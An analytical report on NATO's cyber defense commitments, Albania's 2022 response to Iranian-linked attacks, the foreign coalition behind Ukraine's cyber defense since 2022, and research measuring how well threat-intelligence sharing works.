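NATO adopted its first cyber defense policy in 2008. That year, Estonia and six other members founded the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, which does research and training and commands no forces. At the 2014 Wales summit, NATO's leaders declared that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but they did not define how severe the attack would have to be. ITPro's *NATO adds cyber threats to collective response list* noted that the alliance lacked the capacity to respond to a large cyberattack.

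In the 2016 Cyber Defence Pledge, published by NATO, the leaders wrote that "we are only as strong as our weakest link", which is how linked networks behave in the models. They promised to strengthen national networks, share information, train staff and allocate "adequate resources", without specifying an amount, and ordered an annual assessment. Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* explains that NATO helps members build their own defenses but doesn't provide security for them, partly to prevent free riding.

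Attackers could still do a lot of harm through many small attacks, so in 2021 the allies announced that a series of them could amount to an armed attack. David van Weel, then a NATO assistant secretary general, told journalists he was deliberately making the threshold "less defined", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Russian hackers in mind, NATO takes hard look at cyber strategy*. The researcher Stefan Soesanto objected that the change could lead to escalation because nobody is sure when Article 5 will apply.

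In 2023 the allies made further cyber pledges but classified the documents, according to The Record's *NATO allies' new cyber pledges to remain classified*, so outsiders can't check whether members keep their pledges. In 2024 the allies agreed to set up an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, which will warn military commanders about threats and vulnerabilities, including those in privately owned infrastructure that armed forces depend on. The Atlantic Council gives 2028 as the planned date for the centre.

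NATO members can count spending on cyber defense toward part of the spending target they adopted in The Hague in 2025. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) mentions "space and cyber assets" and the adoption of powerful AI models, but it creates no new duty in cyber defense.

| Step | What members must do | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn center, 2008 | Nothing | Joining, funding and staffing it |
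| Article 5 decision, 2014 | Help a member once the allies agree that it has suffered an armed attack | The kind and amount of help |
| Cyber Defence Pledge, 2016 | Improve national defenses and report on progress, as a political promise | Budgets and methods |
| Statement on cumulative attacks, 2021 | Nothing new | Whether to treat several attacks as one |
| Integrated center, agreed in 2024 | Support the new center as part of NATO | Which national secrets to share with it |
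| The Hague, 2025 | Work toward the spending target | How much of it to spend on cyber defense |
| Ankara, 2026 | Nothing new on cyber defense | Which AI models to adopt nationally |

The Atlantic Council also reports that the allies updated the 2016 pledge in 2026 and made security assessments and joint exercises mandatory. The Ankara declaration doesn't mention this, so the claim needs confirmation from NATO. If it is correct, NATO has moved closer to the minimum standard that the weakest-link model supports.

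### How the allies decide

Any member can ask for consultations under Article 4 if it believes its security, independence or territory is threatened. These can happen quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Estonia and Latvia were among the members that asked for them, and NATO's leaders met by video the next day. But consultations don't commit any member to act, and any joint response needs every member's consent.

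To invoke Article 5, the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, has to agree that an armed attack has taken place. It decides by consensus, without a vote, so any member can block a decision by objecting. Each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which can mean armed force, sanctions, money or technicians.

The allies have invoked Article 5 once, on 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks on the United States. They made the decision conditional on proof that the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed it 20 days later, on 2 October, after American officials had presented evidence. The allies needed that time to establish who was responsible, although nobody doubted that the attack was severe enough.

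A cyberattack is likely to raise doubts about who carried it out and how serious it was. Investigators have to trace it through computers in several countries, and an ally that knows who did it may not want to reveal how it found out. The Atlantic Council published a warning that allies might well disagree about who was responsible. Governments may also disagree about whether a month without public services is comparable to a bombing.

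The need for unanimity makes such disagreements more damaging. NATO has 32 members, and if each independently had a 98 percent chance of accepting the evidence, there would be only a 52 percent chance that all of them would accept it. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, because allies persuade and press those who hesitate. A single government can still delay a decision, and an attacker may try to influence the one most likely to do so.

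But members can help one another without Article 5. Any ally can send specialists or impose sanctions on its own, and Albania got most of its help this way.

### Albania's deliberation in 2022

Albania has sheltered about 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group, since 2014. In 2022, attackers whom Albania and its allies linked to Iran damaged the Albanian government's systems. The main events, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)* and official statements that USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, collected, were:

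| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 2021 | Intruders enter the government's network through a known flaw in Microsoft SharePoint |
| 15 July 2022 | They encrypt and erase data, and the government shuts down online services |
| 12 August | Albania announces that its main public service portal is fully restored |
| 7 September | Albania blames Iran and announces a break in diplomatic relations, and the United States also blames Iran |
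| 8 September | NATO condemns the attack |
| 9 September | The United States imposes sanctions, and a new attack hits Albania's border control system |

The public accusation came 54 days after the July attack. The disruption was serious because Albania provides about 95 percent of its government services online, but Prime Minister Edi Rama said that the damage was minimal compared with the attackers' goals and that they hadn't irreversibly erased any data. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it.

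Given how Rama himself described the damage, Albania would have struggled to argue that it had suffered an armed attack. A failed request would also have revealed a disagreement among the allies that Iran and others could exploit. A weak member may therefore avoid testing the promise of collective defense because it needs others to keep believing that promise.

NATO said in its statement that allies "acknowledge" the attribution to Iran by Albania and other members. NATO did not itself accuse Iran, so every member could support the statement without endorsing the evidence. The statement mentioned possible collective responses, but the attack on the border system followed a day later.

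NATO also had rapid response teams that were supposed to be available within 24 hours. Codreanu writes in *NATO's Approach to Cybersecurity* that Albania didn't request a team and NATO didn't send one. The alliance later sent a delegation to offer what it called "political and practical support", SecurityWeek reported. The most visible technical help came from Microsoft, the FBI and a US military team that spent three months looking for intruders on Albanian networks.

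This arrangement resembles Olson and Zeckhauser's model, in which the largest member provides most of the defense, and it left Albania dependent on American priorities. Martin reported that when an interviewer asked Rama in 2023 about progress toward more support, he replied that "they are not being fully supportive".

The intruders got in through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two years earlier, in 2019. Albanian prosecutors later charged government IT staff with negligence. The prosecutors could enforce something like the standard of care that Varian recommends for weakest-link goods, but NATO has no comparable power over a member that fails to patch its systems.

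Rama has since urged all members to join NATO's Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, through which volunteers remotely help a member under attack. He called the alliance "very fragmented" in cyber defense in remarks published by the Albanian Government. In 2025 he claimed that Albania had one of NATO's best cyber defenses, according to Fakti's *Albania has one of the best cyber defenses in NATO* (2025). If he is right, Albania improved its defenses more because of the attack than because of the 2016 pledge.

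### Lending effects without sharing tools

NATO itself doesn't conduct offensive cyber operations, and almost all its members' cyber forces remain under national command. Since 2018, NATO has used an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies. A commander might ask for a result, such as disabling an enemy radar network for two hours. An ally that can achieve this decides whether to help. If it agrees, it carries out the operation with its own tools, without showing them to other allies.

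Allies work this way because an attack tool may depend on an unpatched vulnerability. An enemy that learns about the flaw can fix it, and the tool stops working. Each additional member that knows about the flaw makes a leak more likely. An ally's intelligence service may also be using the same flaw to access foreign networks, and it could lose that access too.

A group can thus benefit from one member's secret offensive tool without that member revealing it. But the other members can't check whether the tool works or count on its owner to use it for them. Two allies may also be inside the same enemy network without knowing about each other, and one could expose the other.

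This solution doesn't work for defense. Members can't install a patch for a flaw that nobody has reported, so an ally that saves a flaw for an attack leaves the others exposed if the opponent finds it too. If the opponent has a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, the ally has a 54 percent chance of keeping the flaw secret from it for a year. If better AI raises the monthly chance to 30 percent, that falls to about 1 percent. An opponent with stronger AI therefore gives the allies more reason to report flaws and fix them together.

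### What exercises measure

UK Defence Journal's *Three days in Tallinn* describes Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by the Tallinn center. National "blue teams" defend the computer systems of a fictional island, Berylia, against a "red team" that attacks in real time. The blue teams earn points for keeping services running, stopping intrusions and reporting what happened. They also deal with legal questions and the media.

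The scores measure how well a prepared team of specialists defends a test network on a date it knows in advance. Countries choose skilled people for these teams, so the scores reflect an alliance's strongest defenders and give little indication of how well its weakest, such as a hospital with one technician, would defend themselves. The exercise also does not test whether members' governments would agree on who was responsible or send help while their own networks were under attack.

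Cyber Coalition, a separate NATO exercise, is closer to pooled defense because participants practice working together. About 1,300 people took part in 2026, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* (2026). At a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2022, participants experimented with recognizing AI-enabled attacks and using AI in their own operations. Euronews' *How NATO is preparing for a new era of AI cyber attacks* (2022) quotes Alberto Domingo, NATO's technical director for cyberspace, as saying there was still no "collective common approach" for reacting to such attacks. Exercises may help people in different countries get to know one another, but a political decision is still needed about what they may do.

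### The EU's reserve of incident responders

The EU, most of whose members also belong to NATO, has tried to make emergency help less dependent on political consensus. Its Cyber Solidarity Act came into force in February 2025 and created a reserve of private companies that agree in advance to help with serious incidents. When a member state asks for their services, the authority running the reserve must answer within 48 hours, and the act does not require all 27 governments to agree on who carried out the attack.

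The reserve's pool of specialists can run out. The EU gave its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, €36 million to run the reserve for three years, or about €440,000 a year for each member state. If nobody needs emergency help, members can use the prepaid services to test and improve their defenses.

The reserve is too new for anyone to know how it would cope with a large attack on several countries. Under an older EU arrangement, the Cyber Rapid Response Team supported Moldova, which isn't an EU member, in November 2022 and April 2023, according to Codreanu. Two deployments to one country show that such help is feasible, but not that there would be enough of it in a crisis.

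### Why nobody has invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack

Sorin Ducaru, a former NATO official, argues that the 2014 decision has deterred large attacks like the one on Estonia, according to Defense News' *Cyber ambiguity* (2018). Fear of retaliation could plausibly prevent attacks that would kill many people or destroy essential infrastructure. But no NATO member had suffered such a cyberattack before 2014, so their absence since is weak evidence that the decision made a difference. Attackers may also find such attacks too difficult, or prefer to stay undetected so they can keep spying.

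Attacks like the one on Estonia have continued. When Estonia removed a Soviet tank monument near the city of Narva in August 2022, its government reported the largest denial-of-service attacks since 2007. Estonia had not deterred the attackers, but it had become better at preventing their attacks from succeeding, and most people hardly noticed them.

The other reading is that Article 5 doesn't cover what usually happens. Attackers steal data, interrupt services and threaten opponents, but stop well short of anything 32 governments would call an armed attack. Albania's experience supports this reading. Both readings can be true, because a credible threshold can deter the worst attacks and show attackers how much they can safely do. NATO introduced vagueness in 2021 to make that limit harder to find, but this deters attackers only if they believe the allies might act.

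### Decisions at the speed of AI

NATO officials now expect attacks to unfold much faster than the alliance makes decisions. In May 2026, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said that AI could reduce the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it from weeks to hours. Defenders might have only minutes to repair a vulnerability after its discovery, he said, according to Digi24's *NATO avertizează că IA reduce drastic termenele de reacție*. In December he described a drop from years to hours or even minutes, UNN reported. The different starting points suggest that these are rough warnings rather than measurements.

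If they are even roughly right, a team that arrives 24 hours after the Council approves it can help a member recover but can't stop the attack. To block it, members would have to rely on defenses they had already installed and on warnings and patches they could send without asking 32 governments. Automatic retaliation would be much riskier. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that escalation will still depend on an attack's effects, whether or not it used AI, but that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misjudgment. Ellermann-Kingombe also insists on human control.

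NATO's annual spending on cyber defense has risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to UNN. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would cooperate with the alliance through Daybreak, its program for using advanced models in cyber defense. Using such models on NATO's own networks would not necessarily give every member the same protection.

NATO members have had unequal access to the strongest American AI models. According to *Umetna inteligenca v središču varnostnih razprav na prihajajočem vrhu Nata*, a Slovenian article based on Politico's reporting, only a few partners, including Britain, received the models at first, while Germany and other European states spent months seeking access. Anthropic later extended its program to 150 organizations in 15 countries. Even if all 15 were NATO members other than the United States, 16 of the alliance's 32 members would have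 had no organization in the program, and an attacker could have chosen among those less protected countries.

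## Ukraine's cyber defense in 2022 and the coalition behind it

Ukraine did not belong to NATO when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, so no NATO member was obliged to help it under Article 5. Governments, companies and volunteers still gave it far more help with cyber defense than Albania, a NATO member, received that year. Ukraine is the best-documented case of many helpers defending a weaker party's computer networks, although the companies that supplied the defenses wrote much of the documentation.

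### The attacks

Russia relied heavily on wipers, programs that erase a computer's data and often leave it unable to start. The main attacks of early 2022 were:

| Date | Attack | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 January | A wiper disguised as ransomware, and defacement of about 70 government websites | Data lost on dozens of computers; most websites back within days |
| 23 February | A wiper launched against 19 government and infrastructure organizations | Data destroyed hours before the invasion |
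| 24 February | Sabotage of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network | Tens of thousands of modems offline in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| 14 March | A wiper at a Ukrainian bank | Data destroyed |
| 8 April | Malware built to switch off high-voltage substations | No lasting blackout |

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access device. They moved to the part of the network that controlled customers' modems and ordered the modems to overwrite key data in their memory. Most of the active modems in Ukraine on the affected part of the network stopped working. Remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany also stopped working, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. By 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

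It is unclear how much the attack hurt Ukraine's army. Viasat said the attack had not affected the government customers it served directly. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, spoke of a "huge loss in communications". Zhora later said people had misunderstood him and that the army had other ways to communicate.

The attack on the power grid took longer to prepare. Intruders had entered the energy company's network by February at the latest, according to Security Affairs' *Sandworm attacks against Ukraine*. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022), a report by the Slovak security company that helped stop the attack, found that the attackers had built the main program on 23 March and set it to run at 16:10 UTC on 8 April. The program would have sent commands to equipment at eight network addresses. Other programs were to start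 wiping the company's computers about an hour earlier, which would have kept its staff from regaining control of the substations.

Ukrainian specialists stopped the attack with help from ESET and Microsoft. According to an early government document, the attackers had briefly switched off nine substations, but a Ukrainian official called that information preliminary. The attack may have done some damage before it failed.

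### Preparation since 2015

In December 2015, hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid and cut off about 230,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. These attacks gave Ukraine's engineers practice in recovering and gave foreign governments a reason to help. The United States said it had spent $40 million on Ukraine's cyber defenses from 2017 to early 2022.

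In December 2021, US Cyber Command sent Ukraine, with its consent, the largest "hunt forward" team it had yet deployed, which searches a partner's networks for intruders. Cyber National Mission Force's *Before the Invasion* (2022) says that Americans and Ukrainians worked together until March 2022. About 40 American operators took part, according to The Record's *Click Here podcast, Episode 89*, and the joint team removed dozens of pieces of Russian malware from critical networks in the weeks before the invasion. Ukrainian officials told the podcast that this work and their own years of preparation had prevented a disaster.

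Those officials had an incentive to praise both, and nobody can tell how much damage the removed malware would have done. The intruders who targeted the grid were inside the energy company while the joint operation was still under way, so the search either missed them or did not reach that company's network.

The arrangement fits the joint-product model of alliances because the Americans also got a private benefit. They saw Russian malware before anyone used it against American networks.

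### Moving data out of reach

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required the government to keep its data on servers inside the country, where a missile could destroy them. Parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before the invasion. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data center, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Within ten weeks, Microsoft had helped move many of the central government's most important systems to data centers elsewhere in Europe. It provided these services, which it valued at $107 million, free to 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Microsoft put its total support for Ukraine, including aid to businesses, nonprofits and refugees, at $239 million.

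Amazon began helping Ukraine on the day of the invasion, when one of its employees had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London. The two listed the most important data, including the population register and records of land ownership, tax payments and bank accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). Amazon then sent three rugged storage devices from Dublin to Ukraine through Poland. Each could hold up to 80 terabytes, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022).

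By the end of 2022, 27 ministries, 18 universities and dozens of companies had moved over 10 petabytes of data to Amazon's cloud, according to company figures in Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*. The first three devices could have carried at most 2.4 percent of this data. That portion may still have been the most valuable, because a population register takes up little space and a state can hardly work without one.

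Storing a copy of data abroad protects it against missiles and makes recovery from wiper malware much easier. But it does not keep the data secret, and an intruder with an administrator's password can delete files in Germany as easily as files in Kyiv.

Ukraine faced a harder test in 2026, when Russia struck its data centers. On 23 September a strike damaged a data center in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Delo.ua's *Талліннський механізм* (2026) cites a Ukrainian deputy minister who counted more than 30 strikes on data centers in two months. The New Indian Express's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* reports that storing data in allied countries helped limit the losses.

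Russia, which requires companies to store data in the country, did worse when Ukraine struck back. Drones hit three data centers of the technology company Yandex within four days in October, and payments, taxi rides and online orders stopped working for many Russians. The comparison is rough because the two sides used different weapons and Yandex had concentrated its services in six sites. Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days using its other Russian data centers, so spare capacity at home has some of the same value as copies abroad.

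Foreign sites are not always safe either. The New Indian Express also reports that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and that Amazon could not restore access to the data at two of them. Ukraine's hosts were mostly NATO members, which Russia had strong reasons not to bomb, so Ukraine's data gained some of the protection of Article 5, which did not cover Ukraine itself. Relying on foreign hosts also means giving up some control. In 24 Kanal's interview *Облака под обстрелами*, a Ukrainian deputy minister rejected simply moving to infrastructure that the state does not fully control.

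### Sending detections to every customer

When Microsoft's analysts found a new wiper, they wrote a signature, a pattern that security software uses to recognize malware, and sent it over the internet to protected devices in Ukraine and elsewhere. Microsoft says this sometimes took only a few hours. In March, its software used machine-learning models to block a previously unseen wiper at a shipping company in Lviv without a human decision.

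Microsoft's engineers also used a Windows feature called controlled folder access, which stops unapproved programs from changing protected files. Normally each organization's technicians would have to turn it on, which was slow and could be dangerous during an invasion, so the Ukrainian government gave Microsoft special legal authority to turn it on remotely across the country.

If a company can update all the machines itself, the weakest-link rule no longer applies to the group, because nobody has to wait for the slowest technician. But the company then becomes a single point of failure, as CrowdStrike did in 2024.

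ESET's work was closer to ordinary information sharing. Its researchers found a wiper at the Ukrainian bank on 14 March and recognized a new version at the energy company in April. Ukraine's CERT gave indicators from the second attack to Ukrainian energy companies and a limited number of foreign partners. On 12 April, ESET published technical details and file fingerprints, which made information that had been restricted to this group available to anyone.

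Google offered Ukrainian websites free protection from floods of traffic through its Project Shield service, and more than 150 were using it by early March. Google had far more capacity than any attacker was likely to fill, so the service gave each website stronger protection than it could have bought itself.

The companies gained from this too. A signature written for a Ukrainian ministry also protects a paying customer in Texas, and success in a war is good advertising. These benefits help explain why so many companies contributed without a treaty, and suggest that they would be less generous if they learned nothing new from an attack.

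### Connections, donated tools and volunteers

On 26 February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. The first terminals arrived two days later. In early April the US aid agency said it had delivered 5,000 terminals, of which SpaceX had donated nearly three-quarters. Starlink replaced damaged networks and became essential to Ukraine's army.

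Many smaller companies wanted to help but did not know who needed what. Within weeks of the invasion, security executives in the United States set up the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative to collect requests from Ukrainian institutions and match them with donated software, threat intelligence and training. This also reduced the number of relationships needed. For example, 10 companies and 20 institutions would need 200 relationships to deal with one another directly, but only 30 if each dealt with the Collaborative instead.

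Fedorov also called for volunteers, announcing the IT Army of Ukraine on 26 February. It published lists of Russian websites on Telegram and asked people to overwhelm them with traffic. Its channel reached about 300,000 subscribers, though nobody knows how many took part. The volunteers were attacking, so they protected Ukraine only to the extent that they kept Russian specialists busy, which nobody has measured well. Fedorov's appeal shows that a government can recruit a crowd quickly without AI, but such a crowd could not have cleaned up a ministry's network.

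### Why the damage was limited

Before the invasion, many experts had expected cyberattacks to disable Ukraine's power and communications. There are several explanations of why this did not happen, and each would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ukraine and its helpers defended well | Many serious attempts, with fewer successes against well-protected organizations than against similar ones without protection |
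| Russia held back | Orders or unused access showing that Russia could have done more and chose not to |
| Russia planned badly | Attacks that came at the wrong time, or stopped when Russia had used up the access it had prepared |
| Cyberattacks matter little beside missiles | Successful attacks that had little effect on the fighting |

In the first four months of the war, Microsoft counted Russian attempts to use eight kinds of destructive malware against 48 Ukrainian organizations. Russia did avoid malware that spreads by itself, as NotPetya had. It may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with NATO, or it may have expected to govern Ukraine soon and wanted the country's networks intact. This restraint was incomplete, since the Viasat attack spread to other countries.

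The evidence for poor planning is mixed. The attackers timed the Viasat operation to the start of the invasion and spent weeks preparing the grid attack. Destructive attacks then became less frequent as the fighting moved to the Donbas. Russia may have run out of networks it had already entered or had less use for such attacks.

Russia's missile strikes may be a simpler explanation for why some of its cyberattacks had little effect. On 11 March, Russia attacked a government agency in Dnipro with destructive malware and hit government buildings there with conventional weapons. Wiping an office's computers adds little damage if a bomb hits the same office. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov had already found that cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the battlefield in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2016.

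The case that Ukraine's cyber defense was good depends heavily on Microsoft, which reports that defenses withstood attacks "far more often than they have failed". That looks generous given the company's own April report of nearly 40 attacks that permanently destroyed files in hundreds of systems "across dozens of organizations" (quoted in Schneier 2022, *Microsoft Issues Report of Russian Cyberattacks against Ukraine*). If "dozens" means at least 24, then at least half of the 48 organizations attacked by June lost files. The defenders seem to have been better at stopping malware from spreading than at keeping it out, which would still have saved thousands of computers.

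Microsoft also has the best view of attacks on its own cloud customers. Suppose Russia attacks 100 well-protected cloud customers and succeeds against 10, and attacks 100 other organizations and succeeds against 60. If Microsoft sees 90 percent of the attacks on the first group and 30 percent of those on the second, it will observe 27 successes in 120 attacks, a rate of 22.5 percent, when the true rate is 35 percent. Microsoft acknowledges this problem in its figures for Russian spying outside Ukraine, where it saw intruders succeed 29 percent of the time and thought the real rate was probably higher. It did not publish a comparable rate for destructive attacks inside Ukraine.

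Microsoft sells the cloud services that it credits with the success, and Fedorov gave his warmest praise of Amazon at Amazon's own conference. Their accounts may still be true. The most reliable claims are about particular events, such as ESET's analysis of the grid malware, because ESET published fingerprints that other researchers could check and Ukraine's CERT issued its own account. Claims about the course of the war are the least reliable, and Microsoft itself says it cannot evaluate the broader strategic impact of the attacks.

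A better test would use Ukrainian records of every known attempted attack to compare similar Ukrainian organizations with and without foreign protection. Until someone does this, the most reasonable conclusion is that the attack on the grid failed because of good defense, and that Ukraine could withstand the attacks that succeeded because cyberattacks have little military value.

### Failures and dependence

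The worst failure came on 12 December 2023, when hackers destroyed much of the internal network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers. Service took about a week to recover fully, and air-raid alerts failed in some places. Ukraine's security service said the attackers had been inside the network since at least May. They went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Ukraine had nearly two years of wartime experience and foreign help by the time of the attack. Copies of data abroad also do little for a telephone network, because it has to work where its users are.

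A year later, in December 2024, an attack shut down the justice ministry's registers of births, deaths, marriages and property. The government expected repairs to take about two weeks, according to Business Recorder's *Russia conducted mass cyberattack on Ukraine’s state registries, deputy PM says*.

Ukraine also came to depend on helpers who could limit or withdraw their support. In September 2022, Musk refused to extend Starlink's coverage for a Ukrainian naval drone attack near Crimea. The next month he said SpaceX could not pay for the service indefinitely, then reversed himself. Dependence is risky even when the supplier is willing to help, because the service can fail. In July 2025 a software failure took Starlink offline worldwide for about two and a half hours, including at the front.

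Governments can be just as unpredictable. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between the two countries' presidents, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. It resumed after Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. A week without cyber warnings would be a serious gap for a defender with only hours to react, but public reports dealt mainly with military targeting and air-attack warnings, so it is unclear how much cyber threat information Ukraine lost.

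### The Tallinn Mechanism

In December 2023, a group of states set up the Tallinn Mechanism to coordinate civilian cyber aid to Ukraine and reduce reliance on ad hoc donations. Ukraine submits its needs, and members fund projects to meet them. Spain became the fifteenth member in 2026, and the EU, NATO and the World Bank are observers.

The Tallinn Mechanism's funding totals are hard to interpret. The figure in the title of Global Affairs Canada's *Tallinn Mechanism Partners Commit Over 241.7 million euros* (2025) already includes €60.9 million for 2025. In March 2026, the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting* (2026) put the total at €302.6 million, exactly €60.9 million more. Members may have pledged another €60.9 million in the meantime, but it seems more likely that someone counted the same money twice.

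By November 2026, members had allocated just over €32.4 million for that year, about half the sum announced for 2025. "Allocated" and "announced" may not mean the same thing, but the figures do not suggest steady funding. Delo.ua reports that members had completed more than 10 projects and had about 30 more under way. In 2025, Ukraine's CERT dealt with almost 6,000 attacks, 37 percent more than the year before.

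The mechanism is also slow. At the November meeting in Rome, Ukraine proposed a separate fund for urgent needs before the winter, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Україна запропонувала новий механізм оперативної кібердопомоги на зустрічі Талліннського механізму в Римі*. Partners welcomed the idea. After almost three years, the coalition could plan aid together but still lacked money to spend in an emergency.

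### Whose side the technology companies were on

Russia had skilled hackers in 2022, but American companies made the software on Ukrainian computers and ran the cloud services that Ukraine moved its data to. Those companies sided with Ukraine, the weaker country. A coalition defending itself against a capability leader may depend on software and cloud services controlled by the leader or by a company under its laws. A supplier's power to turn on a protection remotely across a whole country, as Microsoft could in Ukraine, would then be a danger, because the supplier could usually turn it off too.

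Such a coalition could still copy much of what Ukraine did. Its members could store copies of one another's registers, exchange indicators of compromise through their CERTs and spend years practicing how to recover from attacks. Updating every machine within hours would be much harder, because the members would need security software that is already installed on most of their computers and comes from a supplier the leader can't control.

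## Measurements of threat-information sharing

Exchanging threat indicators is one of the cheaper parts of Ukraine's defense to copy, and thousands of organizations already do it through ISACs, CERTs and commercial services. Researchers have measured what share of threats these exchanges catch, how late the warnings arrive and whether recipients act on them. The results are mostly disappointing, though some suggest how a coalition could do better.

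### How an indicator travels

Suppose technicians at a hospital find one of its computers sending data to an unfamiliar internet address. They have to establish that the address belongs to an intruder, get a manager or lawyer to approve a report, and send it to their ISAC or national CERT. Analysts there check the report, remove details that would identify the hospital, and decide who may see it. They then send out the address, often in STIX, the de facto standard format according to *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Security software at a second hospital can use this to block the address or alert a technician.

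Removing details protects the victim but deprives the other members of useful information. An address alone doesn't show how the intruder got in, or what to look for once the intruder switches to another address. Delay can also make a warning worthless. If an attacker uses the same address against one hospital a day for thirty days, a warning that takes three days comes too late for three hospitals but reaches the other 27 in time, while one that takes a month helps none of them.

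Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, tracked indicators as they passed from one company to the next. They wrote harmless programs that looked suspicious and submitted them to 30 security vendors. When a vendor ran one, the program contacted a domain name unique to that run and left behind a copy of itself. If another company ran the copy, the copy contacted a new domain name that also recorded the earlier runs. The researchers owned the domains, so they could see who had received what, and when.

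About two-thirds of the 30 vendors ran the programs, but only five (17 percent) shared what they extracted, and only two helped get the domains taken down. Vendors usually extracted the indicators within seconds but took hours or days to share them, which lengthened the time to block or suspend a domain by up to 20 percent. Once an indicator did spread, someone almost always acted on it. In this part of the system, then, more is lost because companies don't share indicators than because recipients ignore them.

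Four vendors collected and redistributed much of the information. A coalition that relied on one of them would have a single point of failure.

### Why members hold back

A hospital that reports a break-in loses some control over who learns about it. Patients may sue, and donors or insurers may lose confidence. Companies also worry that handing over records could violate privacy law, or that exchanging information with competitors could violate antitrust law. Security vendors may also hold back because they sell the information.

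Many groups require members to contribute in return for the information they receive. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) points out that this rule discourages free riding but also excludes organizations with little to offer. In a group of hospitals, those would often be the ones that most need warnings.

In a 2003 model by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, sharing can also lead firms to spend less on their own security. For example, a bank that would investigate ten suspicious programs a month on its own may investigate only six if its partners send it results for the other four. Sharing then saves the bank money without making it safer. In the model, security can rise or fall when firms share, and firms use others' information without contributing their own unless they have some incentive to contribute.

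Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in 2005. In their model, sharing information and investing in security technology reinforce each other, and sharing benefits larger firms and firms in more competitive industries more. Both results may hold, but for different kinds of information. A finished answer, such as "this program is malicious", replaces members' own work, while a lead, such as "intruders are entering through this remote-access tool", makes their search more productive.

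### How little the lists have in common

Organizations can get indicators by subscribing to feeds, which are regularly updated lists. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints, collected from December 2017 to July 2018. Some feeds were public, and others came from paid services or from an exchange run by Facebook with hundreds of participating organizations.

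Most indicators appeared in only one feed. The share was 73 percent for addresses listed for scanning (probing other machines for weaknesses), 88 percent for those listed for guessing passwords, and more than 97 percent for the other four types of threat, including malware and spam. Data from the same feeds in 2016 showed the same pattern.

Low overlap means that combining feeds could widen coverage, but Li and colleagues found that the combined scanning feeds still missed most of the scanners they observed. They used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic comes from machines probing the internet indiscriminately. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2 percent of them. Even among scanners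 that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed about 10 percent.

These figures probably exaggerate how much protection the members lost. Many scanners look for flaws that defenders fixed decades ago, and leaving these scanners out may make a feed more useful. On the other hand, an intruder who contacts only one hospital leaves far fewer traces for a feed to collect than a machine that probes millions of addresses.

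The feeds were also late. For addresses that appeared in both, the median delay between the telescope detecting an address and a typical scanning feed listing it was one to three days. For one feed, it was almost nine days. Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A hospital that blocks everything on such a list may cut off its staff from services they need, so somebody has to check the entries first, which adds to the delay.

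Paying more did not solve these problems. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial services, which one of the researchers could access as an intern at a company that subscribed to both. High-end services like these cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5 to 4.0 percent of the indicators for these groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. The highest figure for any group was 21 percent.

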